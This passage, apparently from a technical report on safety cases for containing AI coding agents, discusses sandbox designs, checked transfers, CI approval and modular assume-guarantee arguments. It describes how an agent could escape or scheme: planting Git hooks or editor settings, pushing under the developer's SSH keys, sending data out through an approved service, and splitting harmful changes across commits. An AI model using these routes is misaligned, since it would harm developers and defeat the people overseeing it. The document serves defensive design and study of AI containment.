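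VS Code's Restricted Mode is an attempt at this repair. The new assumption is that the editor and everything it loads obey the mode. VS Code warns that a malicious extension can ignore it, and users can override the setting that disables an extension in untrusted folders. The editor also trusts a folder automatically when it is attached to a running Docker container, so a developer who attached it to the agent's container, perhaps to see the files more easily, would turn off the protection for that window.

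The mode also has to take effect early enough. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes three vulnerabilities in its coding agent, Claude Code, that let a project's code run before the user had agreed to anything. In one case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, before it asked whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed all three by postponing that work until after the user's decision. Claude Code already had a trust prompt, so having one is weak evidence that nothing runs before it.

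This fix suits a developer who only wants to read the agent's work, but one who also runs and debugs code in the same window will soon want to leave Restricted Mode.

### Moving the editor inside the boundary

If the editor and its helpers run in the sandbox with the agent, the agent's guarantee still doesn't imply s′ = s, but this no longer matters for the workstation because the component in the parallel rule is now the sandbox with both programs inside. The sandbox has to enforce b′ = b and o′ = o for whatever runs there. The agent can make the editor start any program, but that program is under the same restrictions as the agent.

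NVIDIA recommends isolating the whole editor and everything it starts, where possible under a separate user account. That would include the hooks and local MCP servers that Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover.

The new assumption is about the access the editor brings into the sandbox. If the developer signs in to a code-hosting service from inside the sandbox, the agent may be able to use that session. The editor must also lose its access to the container daemon, or the agent could use it to change b. Finally, the developer needs a way to see the editor's window, and that connection adds another part of the boundary that the agent can attack.

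### Checking what crosses the boundary

Under the last repair, the agent works on a private copy of the project and the editor opens the developer's copy. The agent can change neither s nor f in the developer's copy, so its guarantee satisfies the editor's rely condition. A third component, the transfer step, copies finished work into the developer's copy. Its guarantee must also satisfy the editor's rely condition, so the developer checks that this guarantee implies s′ = s. It does if the step copies ordinary files and never settings. If the agent proposes a useful change to the settings, the developer can make that change in the editor, which updates s and u together.

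Docker offers a version of this called clone mode. The agent can read the developer's repository but writes only to its own clone, and nothing enters the developer's files until the developer fetches and merges it. Even an agent with full control of its virtual machine cannot plant a Git hook in the developer's copy. The agent can still read everything there, including untracked files that contain passwords, so clone mode doesn't prevent disclosure.

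GitHub has built a more automated transfer for agents that run inside its CI service. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent can only queue proposed changes. After it exits, other software checks their type, number (a project might allow three pull requests per run) and content. A separate job with write permission then applies the changes that pass. GitHub says that even a fully compromised agent cannot directly modify the repository. However, such an agent can still propose a harmful change that passes the checks.

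The new assumption is that the check catches harmful content, runs none of the content it inspects, and approves exactly the version that the transfer then copies. Catching harmful content is demanding if the checker is a person. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, admit that this review is a burden and far from trivial, especially if an agent is hiding something. The advantage is that the reviewer sees one finished result instead of approving every step.

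A harmful Rust macro could pass this review as ordinary code, so the transfer works best with a rule against building or running the project on the workstation. The containment claim already requires this rule.

### Repairs for the daemon

One of the eight assumptions, that the daemon gives containers access only to listed folders, is false in Docker's default configuration. The simplest fix is to block the agent from reaching the daemon through its socket or over the network. The agent's guarantee then includes that it sends the daemon no requests. Any project file that describes a container has to count as part of s, because the editor might turn it into a request. The new assumption is that no other program forwards the agent's requests to the daemon. With this change, the agent can't build or start containers, which some projects need for their tests.

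A separate virtual machine avoids that drawback. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor controls its access to the real hardware. Docker's product for agents, Docker Sandboxes, gives each agent a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly, with its own Docker daemon inside. The agent can tell this daemon to share any folder in the virtual machine, but the machine contains only its own folders and those the workstation shares with it. The safety case no longer needs the daemon to refuse any request, but it now assumes that the hypervisor confines whatever the daemon does.

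Docker says the agent has no path to the workstation's own daemon, except through local MCP servers. These servers can run on the workstation, and any that start a container use the workstation's daemon to do so. Each of these servers is surrounding software and needs its own assumption record.

### Repairs for CI

The CI service has to run the agent's code, so it cannot treat that code as data. The developer can instead split the work into one job that tests the code and another that publishes it.

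The testing job runs on a disposable machine with no keys. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* recommends that projects with their own build machines destroy the environment after each job, keep sensitive data off it and limit its network access. With this design, preventing key exposure depends on the CI service never giving a build a stored key or a token that can do more than read the code, which is the property in the service's record. GitHub advises giving the token read-only access by default.

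The publishing job does need keys, but GitHub can withhold them until a required reviewer approves the job. The job's precondition then follows from the review, whereas it could not follow from the agent's postcondition. The safety case must now assume that the reviewer would notice a harmful change and that the job uses only what the reviewer saw. If the publishing job reused a file built by the testing job, unreviewed code could have altered that file.

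By default, GitHub requires a similar review for its own coding agent, Copilot. A push from Copilot starts no CI jobs until a person approves them, and GitHub's *Configuring agent settings* tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the CI instructions. In June 2026, GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* announced the same procedure for pull requests from its automation account, which previously could not run CI jobs.

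These rules depend on the service identifying code as machine-written. In the example deployment, the developer pushes the agent's work from a personal account, so the service would not require approval. Pushing it from a separate account with fewer rights would fix this, assuming the agent's work never arrives any other way. That assumption can fail because Docker Sandboxes, by default, lets processes in the sandbox authenticate with the developer's SSH keys, though they cannot see the keys themselves. If the network rules also allow a connection to the repository, the agent could push under the developer's name.

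### Containment in Anthropic's products

Anthropic's account shows how one company chose among these repairs for three products, and what went wrong.

| Product | Isolation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, when it runs code | A container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last for one session. A program called gVisor handles most system calls in place of the server's kernel. | No code runs on the user's machine. The aim is to protect Anthropic's systems and keep customers apart. |
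| Claude Code | An operating-system sandbox on the user's machine. Commands can write only in the workspace and have no network access by default. | Developers need their own files and tools, and can usually judge a shell command. |
| Claude Cowork, for office work | A virtual machine that can see the workspace folder the user chose and a settings folder. | Most users can't judge a shell command, so the boundary must not depend on their approval. |

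Claude Code originally had no sandbox and asked the user before each write, command or network connection. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the requests accumulated. The high approval rate could also mean that most requests were harmless, but it still makes approval poor evidence for a safety claim about an agent that may be looking for a gap in its containment. Adding a sandbox cut requests by 84%.

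The most useful lesson for a safety case comes from Claude Cowork's network filter, which allowed connections only to approved destinations. These included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. Someone outside the company showed that data could still leave through that service and end up in a stranger's account. The filter worked as designed, but it checked only where traffic was going. Anthropic now thinks of an approved destination as a "capability grant" because it gives the agent every function available there. In rely-guarantee terms, "the agent contacts only this service" does not imply "the agent sends data only to the user's account." Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that rejects requests unless they carry the session's own credentials.

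Anthropic also reports that standard isolation software held up across its products, while components it wrote itself, including the network filter, failed. This is a problem for checked transfers because the checking software is often new and specific to one product. A developer who adds a checker to avoid relying on the editor may be relying on a program that few people have tried to break instead of a widely used one.

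Standard software may not be strong enough either. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a security tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills, and that even a display gives the agent more to attack. Anthropic was describing failures it had seen in its products, while the tester was deliberately trying to get an agent out, so the tester's result is more relevant to a claim that has to hold whatever the agent tries. A safety case that depends on a virtual machine therefore has to specify which hypervisor it uses and which optional features are turned off.

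### Three current designs

NVIDIA recommends putting the editor inside the boundary, whereas Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, leaves even the agent program on the workstation and sends only its commands to a sandbox. Vyskočil and colleagues built Terok, an open-source system that puts the agent in a container and its work in a separate repository where a person can check it.

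| Design | What it confines | How work reaches the developer | Main remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated editor (NVIDIA) | The agent, the editor and everything they start | The developer works inside the boundary | Nothing valuable comes in with the editor |
| External sandbox (Willison) | The commands the agent runs | Through a shared folder | The agent program sends every command to the sandbox, and outside programs handle the folder safely |
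| Container with a repository gate (Vyskočil and colleagues) | The agent and its commands | After review in a separate repository | The container holds and the reviewer notices harmful changes |

Willison chose the external sandbox because it prevents the agent from modifying itself or its immediate environment, and because the boundary is easier to audit. The three prototypes use different technologies, including an emulator that runs inside Node.js, but share one protocol, so a developer can change the sandbox without changing the agent. They allow no network access by default. In the simplest setup, though, the sandbox can write to the project folder on the workstation. If an editor opens that folder, the same mismatch as before arises, so this design also needs one of the other repairs.

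Anthropic similarly changed the design of Claude Cowork. The agent program originally ran inside the virtual machine, so the product stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent program out, kept code execution inside, and judged the effect on security to be minimal. That judgment is reasonable if the agent program can't be made to run commands outside the virtual machine. Anthropic identifies a weakness of this kind in Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox determines whether each command has to run inside it.

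Terok comes closest to a complete repair for the example, because the agent can't write to the developer's repository. Terok also has a firewall, and it keeps keys outside the container and adds them to requests as they leave. Its designers say explicitly that they trust the workstation, its kernel and the container software, and that they treat escape from the container as out of scope. A safety case for the example can't exclude escape, because its claim covers whatever the agent tries. Terok can run the agent in a microVM instead, but this option is still experimental.

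For the example deployment, a private copy with a checked transfer is the best starting point. It protects both the editor's settings and Git's hooks, and the developer can keep using the same editor for review in Restricted Mode. The agent should work in a microVM with its own daemon, and all builds should run there or on CI machines without keys.

### What isolation costs

How much isolation slows an agent depends heavily on what the agent is doing. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that healthcare agents running under gVisor took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer to open a network connection, which hardly matters when the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Their sequential file reads were about 20 to 40% slower, but the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model.

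A coding agent that builds a large project has a different workload, because builds often involve constantly opening and closing files. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* estimates that gVisor can make programs that do this run 10 to 200 times slower, while it makes simple system calls about twice as slow and adds almost no overhead to pure computation. *Sandlock* (2026) adds that some build tools depend on details of system calls that gVisor may not reproduce.

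Virtual machines add less overhead than their reputation suggests. Firecracker, a microVM system, can start a machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory, according to Anthropic's guide. That startup time is long for a Python command that takes 50 milliseconds, but an agent can use one machine for a whole session. Isolation creates a larger problem for the people overseeing the agent, because it also keeps out monitoring software. Companies that evaluated Claude Cowork found that their security tools could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets them collect logs afterwards, which is slower than watching live.

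### When users loosen the boundary

The usual objection to tight boundaries is that they break ordinary work, so people remove them. *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution* (O'Shei, 2026) describes how this happens. A project's tests fail because the sandbox blocks their connection to a database or an internal service, and the developer permits one connection after another until little isolation is left.

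A small survey suggests that many people never isolate their coding agents. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, questioned 68 users of these agents. Only 26 currently ran them in an isolated environment, 7 had stopped, and 35 had never done so. Of the 7 who had stopped, 6 said the security benefit was not worth the effort. The 33 current and former users complained most often about network connections and having to set everything up again (8 each), though 9 of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. The survey was informal, and because a third of the respondents worked in cybersecurity, Prasakis expects the true rate of use to be lower.

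Some problems come from details that a designer can fix. Prasakis compared five microVM sandboxes, and three could make a program's network port available to the workstation only if the user had named the port before starting. Prasakis's own sandbox makes ports available automatically, and Prasakis deliberately accepts the risk that a malicious agent will offer a harmful service to the workstation. Because that risk is written down, a safety case can include the trade-off.

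Vendors loosen controls too. In March 2026, GitHub introduced a setting that lets Copilot's code run in CI without a person's approval, because waiting for approval slowed down feedback (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). A safety case that relies on this approval is wrong about every repository where an administrator has enabled the setting.

Less supervision can be reasonable if the boundary is strong enough. In *My Agentic Coding Setup, July 2026*, Denicola (2026) put the agents in a disposable virtual machine to keep approval requests to a minimum. This design replaces the assumption that a person will stop a harmful command with the assumption that the virtual machine will contain it, which doesn't depend on a person staying attentive through repeated requests.

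The safety case has to describe the configuration people actually run, because every step in its argument depends on the guarantees that configuration enforces. If a developer opens the company's internal network to the agent so that the tests will pass, the agent can then use every function of every service it can reach there. The argument about the original settings may still be valid, but it no longer applies to this deployment.

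A developer can reduce the pressure on users to loosen the sandbox by building the real project in it before settling the rules, and by putting a test database inside the boundary. The safety case can then include a few approved variations, such as access to one package server, each with its own implications and assumption records. NVIDIA recommends company-wide prohibitions that individual users cannot override, which would prevent the worst changes. Any other user change should suspend the containment claim until someone redoes the analysis. A vendor with thousands of customers needs to know how many of them have turned the sandbox off, because an argument based on the default settings does not apply to those customers.

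## Combining the safety arguments of separate components

The design recommended for the example deployment combines programs from several suppliers: a virtual machine for the agent, a transfer step, an editor, Git and a CI service. A single argument covering all of them would be hard to write and harder to maintain, because an update to one program could affect claims anywhere in the argument. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) describes an attempt to write such an argument for a self-navigating ferry. It needed too many claims with too many links between them, and the companies that shared responsibility did not necessarily want to show one another all their details. McGeorge and Glomsrud, of the Norwegian company DNV, split the argument into modules instead.

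### Modules, borrowed claims and contracts

*Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) extended Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to modules for a kind of aircraft computer whose owners can rearrange its software. A conventional safety case covers one fixed arrangement, so every change could require a new safety case. In Kelly's scheme, each module has its own claims, argument and evidence, and an interface that lists the claims it supports and the claims it needs other modules to support. The interface also lists all the module's evidence and context, including assumptions made deep inside the argument, because an undeclared assumption can make reuse dangerous. Kelly's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost in 1996 after engineers reused guidance software written for the Ariane 4's flight path.

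An author can reuse a claim from another module through an "away goal", which repeats the claim and identifies the module that supports it. For example, the module for the whole deployment might reuse the claim "The editor runs no code from the project folder" from the editor's module. According to SCSC, an author who does this also asserts that the context of the two modules is consistent. If the editor's module covers only untrusted folders, its claim can't be reused for a deployment that attaches VS Code to a container, because VS Code then trusts the folder automatically.

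An away goal names a particular module, so a developer who changed editors would have to revise the deployment's module too. A contract module avoids this. The developer marks the goal in the deployment's module as needing support from a contract, and the contract module contains the argument connecting that goal to a claim about the editor. After changing editors, the developer replaces the editor's module and revises the contract, but does not need to change the deployment's argument.

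Kelly first proposed recording each contract as a table. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues tried this in an aerospace case study in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*. They found that the table had no place for the reasoning between two claims and that the diagram didn't show the connection, so they wrote the contract as a small GSN argument.

In one example, an application needs its computer to prevent undesired communication with other applications. The computer's module includes the claim that partitions keep applications apart, but the supporting argument covers only partitions p and q. The contract has to state that limit, or a reader will think the claim covers every partition.

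The contexts of two modules will almost never match exactly, since the computer's module may refer to operating modes that the application's developers have never heard of. Fenn and colleagues therefore require only that the supporting claim establish the needed claim within the needed claim's context, and that both contexts can be true at once.

### Assume-guarantee contracts and refinement

Engineers also use "contract" for something else. A GSN contract is an argument that connects modules, while an assume-guarantee contract specifies one component. We can write it as

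K = (A, G)

which means that if the assumptions A hold in the component's environment, the component provides the guarantee G. Rely and guarantee conditions divide responsibility in the same way, but they describe changes to shared data, whereas A and G can describe any property.

Refinement determines whether one contract can replace another. K′ = (A′, G′) refines K = (A, G) if

A ⇒ A′ and (A ∧ G′) ⇒ G

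The first condition means that the new component needs nothing beyond what the old contract assumed. The second means that, under the old assumptions, the new guarantee implies the old one. Any component that satisfies K′ therefore also satisfies K.

Suppose contract K guarantees that an editor runs no code from the project folder, assuming that the folder is untrusted and every extension comes from an approved list. The contract of a plain text viewer that never runs any other program refines K, because it needs neither assumption and guarantees more. The contract of an editor that also needs the developer to keep its terminal closed does not refine K, even if its guarantee is identical, because nothing in K ensures that the terminal stays closed.

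### One argument for each component and each connection

McGeorge and Glomsrud's *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) uses both kinds of contract. It starts with a plan that gives each component an assume-guarantee contract and shows what supports each assumption. It also applies the term "refinement" to single statements, where a guarantee refines an assumption if the assumption is true whenever the guarantee is.

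One example is a system with three components. Each component has a contract, as does the whole system. Four refinements link these contracts, so the safety case has eight modules. Each of the four component modules contains an argument that a component's guarantee follows from its assumptions. Each of the four refinement modules, drawn as GSN contracts, contains an argument that a guarantee or assumption in one contract establishes an assumption in another. Specialists can write the component modules without learning contract theory or knowing how the other components work.

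The plan adapts earlier work by Nešić and colleagues, in which a component's guarantee could directly support the system's guarantee. McGeorge and Glomsrud instead have the system's module rely on an assumption, and a separate refinement module shows that the component satisfies it. If a supplier changes the component, engineers have to review the refinement module but can leave the system's own argument unchanged.

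The theory shows that the contracts fit together, but specialists still have to judge whether the contracts cover everything that matters. In their later work on the ferry, McGeorge and Glomsrud suggest that reviewers ask of each contract in the plan whether its guarantee could fail even if all the assumptions were true. For each refinement, reviewers ask whether the supporting statement could be true while the assumption it supports is false.

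### The modules for the example deployment

The recommended design has five components besides the deployment as a whole. The agent's container daemon runs inside the virtual machine, so the sandbox's module covers it. (If the developer also runs a daemon on the workstation, that daemon needs a module of its own.)

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | No program with the developer's permissions changes the virtual machine's settings. | The agent's processes change nothing outside the virtual machine, except by offering files to the transfer step. |
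| Transfer step | Nothing about the other components | It copies only ordinary files that a reviewer has approved, and only into the project folder. |
| Editor | The project folder is untrusted. | The editor and its helpers run no code from the folder. |
| Git | Neither the agent's processes nor the transfer step changes Git's settings or hook scripts. | Git runs only programs that the developer has configured. |
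| CI service | The repository has no access to stored keys. | Pushed code runs only on temporary machines and receives no keys. |

The sixth component module covers the deployment, and its guarantee is the containment claim. It relies on assumptions about each of the five components. It also assumes that only an administrator account can change the virtual machine's settings, that the folder stays untrusted, that the repository contains no keys, that no other program opens the project's files, and that the developer runs none of the project's code on the workstation.

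Ten refinement modules connect the six component modules:

| From | To | What the module has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Sandbox | Programs with the developer's permissions cannot use the administrator account. |
| Deployment | Editor | Keeping the folder untrusted includes every folder above it. |
| Deployment | CI service | The repository inherits no keys from the organisation's account. |
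| Sandbox | Git | Git's settings and hooks are outside the virtual machine. |
| Transfer step | Git | "Ordinary files" excludes Git's settings and hooks. |
| Sandbox | Deployment | The agent can affect the workstation only through the transfer step. |
| Transfer step | Deployment | The agent's work can change files only in the project folder. |
| Editor | Deployment | The editor does nothing with the agent's files except display them and save the developer's edits. |
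| Git | Deployment | Git runs no agent-written code. |
| CI service | Deployment | Pushed code affects nothing beyond the temporary machines. |

The last three refinements fail as written. A developer may have configured Git to run a code formatter before each commit, and some formatters load plug-ins from the project. Git's guarantee still holds because the developer chose the formatter, but the formatter can run agent-written code on the workstation. An editor that runs no code might still fetch a picture from a web address in one of the agent's files, which could send information to whoever controls that address. Code on a temporary CI machine can attack other computers if the machine has an open internet connection.

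The developer could fix these problems by moving the formatter into the virtual machine, blocking the editor's network access and limiting the CI machines' connections. Testing each component against its guarantee would not have revealed the problems, because every component meets its guarantee.

Letting only an administrator change the virtual machine's settings also removes the circular dependence between the sandbox and the editor. SCSC allows two modules to support each other only if the argument doesn't become circular. A developer who kept the circular design would have to include the proof that neither program can be the first to break its guarantee.

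### Components sold with conditions of use

In some industries, suppliers provide part of the argument for a safety case that they expect their customers to build. In ISO 26262, the international standard for road vehicles, a "safety element out of context" is a part developed without a particular vehicle in mind. A chip maker, for example, doesn't know which car will use its chip, so it writes down the safety requirements and conditions it assumes. The carmaker then checks each assumption against the actual car. If one is false, somebody must change the car or the chip, or show that the difference doesn't matter.

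IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, requires suppliers to provide a safety manual for each component they offer as compliant. For software, the manual identifies the configuration it covers, the limits on its use and any known faults. The European railway standard EN 50129 requires a signalling product's safety case to list safety-related application conditions, such as a maximum time between inspections. The company that installs the product must meet each condition or pass it on to the railway operator.

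These documents contain the assumptions of an assume-guarantee contract. They depend on a supplier that knows customers will use its product for safety and has a commercial reason to support those customers. A company that makes a general-purpose editor usually has no such reason.

### A robotics company and Google DeepMind's safety argument

AI developers have published some safety arguments, but a customer may not be able to reuse them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) reports a trial with a fictional company, RobotCorp. RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people in car factories and laboratories, and it wanted to use a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write its product code.

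The trial mainly tested a method for showing whether a decision-maker understands a safety case well enough to rely on it. Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy worked on it for 12 weeks, with support from a research leader and the method's developer. They played either a domain expert who prepares the justification or the decision-maker who has to use it. They also sketched how the method would apply to a much less certain subject, the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

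Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 lacked the stealth and awareness of its situation needed to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims that conflict with those of its users. RobotCorp hoped to use this as a ready-made component argument, but Barrett and colleagues found three obstacles.

The argument covered only use inside Google. It assumed that Google's oversight would catch a model unless it was exceptionally stealthy, but a customer who buys access to Gemini does not get Google's reviewers and monitoring. Barrett and colleagues conclude that Google DeepMind's argument, presented as one about the model's inability, was really about control. In contract terms, the guarantee depended on an assumption that RobotCorp did not meet.

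The threshold for harm was also far too high. Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm", and an earlier review took it to mean more than $1 billion. RobotCorp set its limit at $10 million and also treated any death, or injuries to more than one person, as unacceptable. Even if an argument rules out billion-dollar losses, the agent might still cause a $50 million loss or kill a factory worker.

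The third obstacle, which would matter even inside Google, is that Google DeepMind's researchers and the outside reviewers had identified defeaters that nobody had resolved. For example, the evaluations compared the model with people whose scores were noisy, and on two of the five tasks the result could be reversed. The argument also did not show that every route to harm requires stealth.

The team therefore narrowed the proposed use from the whole company to its product developers, and widened the system boundary beyond the coding agent to include the software development process, how the company learns from problems, and the robots' surroundings. The wider boundary gave them more places to add controls. In the new case, the robots have physical limits that software can't override, and all code is checked before it enters the product. These checks cover the agent's whole history of changes,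 because harmful behaviour could be spread across several changes that each look harmless.

The team also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to spend more money on building the controls and gathering evidence for a later deployment decision. The team could not support the original decision. The new one, for a project review, is less critical, and the company can reverse it.

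The top claim is that RobotCorp's agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm "over the next 3 months". The claim applies to a specific model version, set of permissions and scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools). If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but not merge it until the company has repeated the checks. The team compares this to what vehicle safety standards require when a manufacturer modifies a system.

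The three-month limit does not apply to the products. RobotCorp counts harm over the whole life of any robot that contains the agent's code, and suspending the agent does not affect robots already in use. If RobotCorp confirms that the agent has schemed, it also has to examine every released version that contains the agent's work and recall products if necessary.

The new case is unfinished. It allows a risk of 1 in 20,000 for harm involving human malice, 1 in 40,000 for the agent's mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming, which add up to 1 in 10,000. But it assigns all of the scheming allowance to harm through product code, leaving nothing for harm the agent might do directly to RobotCorp's own systems. The team says it has not settled this split, and it lists the lack of a derivation for the 1 in 10,000 target as an open defeater. Most of the evidence for the new controls is still "to be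 gathered". The trial makes clear why the old argument did not transfer, but it provides little evidence that the replacement would work.

One of the draft's claims requires that the agent did not write or modify the CI system or other tools that produce safety evidence. In the example deployment, the agent writes both the tests and the build instructions, so a passing CI result is not independent evidence about the agent's code.

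Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply component safety arguments with their models, including the conditions under which each claim holds and what the customer has to do. Developers would also describe how the model can fail or be attacked, including ways it might scheme, so that customers do not have to work this out from the outside. They would publish capability results for an identified configuration to help customers judge what kind of adversary their controls must handle.

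Publishing possible attack routes could help attackers, so a developer might disclose them only to customers. The researchers also expect that arguments from inability, which hold that a model is safe because it can't cause harm, will stop working for the most capable models. An argument that a model is safe everywhere because its aims are acceptable would be just as useful to customers, but the researchers don't know of one.

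### When the supplier offers no argument

RobotCorp at least had an argument to examine. Most makers of editors and CI services offer none, so the developer has to write the component module as an outsider. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has rules for this situation. It defines "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) as software that was not developed for use in a medical device or whose development records are inadequate, so even a famous company's well-tested product can be SOUP.

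The manufacturer must identify each such item by name, maker and exact version. For all but the lowest safety class, it must also specify what the item must do and what hardware and software the item needs. If the item's failure could contribute to a dangerous situation, the manufacturer checks the supplier's published list of known faults for that version. It also plans how it will assess updates and patches. When software could cause death or serious injury, the manufacturer must identify any separation between software items that is needed to control risk, and show that it works.

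The assumption records already cover much of this, but the list of known faults is worth adding. The list may still omit relevant behavior, because an editor's maker may not consider it a fault that the editor starts programs from project settings. The developer should therefore check the fault list and also search the maker's documentation for features that could violate the contract.

If the evidence is still inadequate, the developer has three reasonable options. The first is to ask the maker a narrow question, such as whether anything can run before the user decides to trust a folder. A maker that would never write a safety case may still answer that. The second is to make the safety case rely less on the program, for instance by putting the editor in its own virtual machine, so that the module has to support a much weaker guarantee. The third is to use a simpler program whose contract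 refines the one the deployment needs. Until one of these succeeds, the claim about the editor should stay marked as unfinished.

### Why ordinary use says little about an agent that probes

A popular editor has a long record of use, and safety standards sometimes accept such a record as a "proven in use" argument. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is

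e^(−λT)

If a component fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing no failures in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 30% when λT is about 1.2. After T hours without a failure, we can therefore be 70% confident that the rate is below 1.2/T. ISO 26262 uses this reasoning for existing parts, and its most demanding level requires about 1.2 billion hours of use without a relevant incident.

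An editor with 10 million users who each work 1,000 hours a year would reach that total in about six weeks. The result would seem to support a failure rate below one in a billion hours, but it would be almost worthless for the containment claim. To see why, let p(x) be how often the input x occurs in an hour of ordinary use, and let f(x) be 1 if that input makes the editor violate its guarantee and 0 otherwise. The observed rate is then

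λ = Σ p(x) f(x)

where the sum covers all inputs. A record of safe use shows that this sum is small. It may be small because no input causes a violation, or because the inputs that do are extremely rare. Suppose one strange combination of settings appears by accident once in a trillion hours. Ten million users will probably never encounter it, but an agent that discovers the combination can write it to a file within seconds. The agent changes p(x), and the record provides no limit on f(x).

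The standards restrict these arguments in ways that exclude the editor. IEC 61508 requires evidence about a specific configuration, used in conditions the same as or close to the new ones, and opening files written by a possible adversary is not close to opening ordinary projects. Each monthly change to the editor also starts a new record, unless somebody shows that the change doesn't matter. The count is reliable only if users notice and report violations, but many would consider it a useful feature when project settings start a program.

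Ordinary use is still good evidence about accidents, such as whether the editor damages files when it saves them. Another rule in IEC 62304 suits deliberate attempts better. It requires manufacturers to assume that a software failure will happen when they decide how dangerous it could be. The developer can likewise assume that the agent will find any input that breaks the editor's guarantee, and then work out what the rest of the design would prevent.

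### Whether safety can be assembled from parts

Leveson has long argued that safety is a property of a whole system. Her usual example is that nobody can tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining one valve, because a valve that works perfectly may be dangerous in one plant and harmless in another. Her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* also criticise safety work that covers only a system's technical components and assumes that the system will never change. If she is right, sixteen well-argued modules could still describe an unsafe deployment.

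A recent proof supports part of her argument. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, represents an AI system by the capabilities it has and the rules by which some capabilities produce others. The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything the system can eventually reach from that set. Suppose the capabilities u₁ and u₂ together produce a forbidden capability f, but neither does so alone. Then

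cl({u₁}) = {u₁}
cl({u₂}) = {u₂}
cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

An agent with only u₁ and an agent with only u₂ are each safe, but together they can reach f. In the example deployment, u₁ could be the ability to write build instructions, which the agent has, and u₂ could be access to a publishing key, which a badly configured CI service has. Combined, these abilities let the agent publish software under the project's name.

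Spera acknowledges that the counterexample is deliberately simple and that mathematicians already knew of the same effect in other systems. The new claim is about what the effect implies for AI agents built from separately checked parts. Of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks of agents using several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed more than one capability at once. Such combinations are therefore common, but the figure does not measure how often they are dangerous.

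The proof rules out adding together claims of the form "this component is safe on its own", but not contracts, which have to state what each component assumes about the others. In the example, the claim about the agent would become "the agent cannot publish software, provided that no build it controls receives a publishing key". Somebody would then have to show that the CI service meets this condition, which would fail if the service supplies the key. As Spera notes, the danger arises without any component breaking a guarantee, but a refinement module exposed a problem of the same kind with Git and the formatter. A combination that nobody thought of is harder to handle, because it won't appear in any contract.

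Supporters of modular safety cases do not claim that component arguments are enough. Kelly calls it a "misconception" that a modular case cannot deal with the behaviour of the whole system, and wants separate modules for interactions and combined effects. Bate and Kelly (2003) add that such arguments depend on designers deliberately giving the system properties such as independence between components. In his slides *Compositional Certification*, Rushby accepts that security is a property of the whole system, but sees a compelling case for basing most of its evaluation on earlier evaluations of components. Otherwise, every customer would have to examine the same operating system from scratch.

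The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because each side is strongest on a different task. Leveson's objection is most convincing about finding hazards, since separate reviews tend to miss interactions. Modules are most useful for checking and maintaining an argument once the interactions are known. McGeorge and Glomsrud combine the two approaches in their work on the ferry. They say that emergent failures would be very hard to find without a model of which parts can act on which others, and suggest an STPA control structure for all but simple, well-understood components.

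For the example deployment, the developer should therefore analyse the whole system before writing any contracts, and repeat the analysis whenever a new component or connection appears. If the developer adds a second agent in its own virtual machine, both sandbox modules may still be correct. But the two agents could split a harmful change between them, and a reviewer who checks each agent's files separately could approve both halves. The transfer step would then need a stronger contract that requires the reviewer to examine the combined result.

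## Machine-checked containment and the assumptions outside the proof

The agent in the example deployment can write any file and run any command inside its container, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of what it might do. A machine-checked proof can cover all of it. Someone writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows logically. This gives certainty about a mathematical model of the system, but the model may differ from the software that runs.

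### The agent as an arbitrary source of actions

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply this method to an agentic framework, the ordinary software that carries out the actions specified in a model's output. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The AI model appears in the Dafny program as a procedure with no body. The program specifies only the type of value the procedure returns, so the proof must hold for every value of that type. Programmers call this technique "havoc".

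The type lists the kinds of action an agent can request, with details such as a file's path. There are infinitely many possible paths, but the proof needs only as many cases as the framework's code distinguishes. Suppose the framework should let the agent read files only in its workspace, and keeps a list of the files it has read. The list starts empty. If the agent requests a path in the workspace, the framework adds that path, so the list still contains only workspace paths. If the agent requests any other path, the framework refuses and leaves the list unchanged. The list therefore contains only workspace paths after any number of requests in any order, even if an adversary chose them.

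### From requested actions to real effects

A correct list would be worthless if the framework also read forbidden files without recording them. Moon and Varshney therefore state the safety policy in terms of boundary events, which are the effects the framework produces at its edge, such as reading a file or calling a tool. A refused action produces an event with no effect. The policy is a condition

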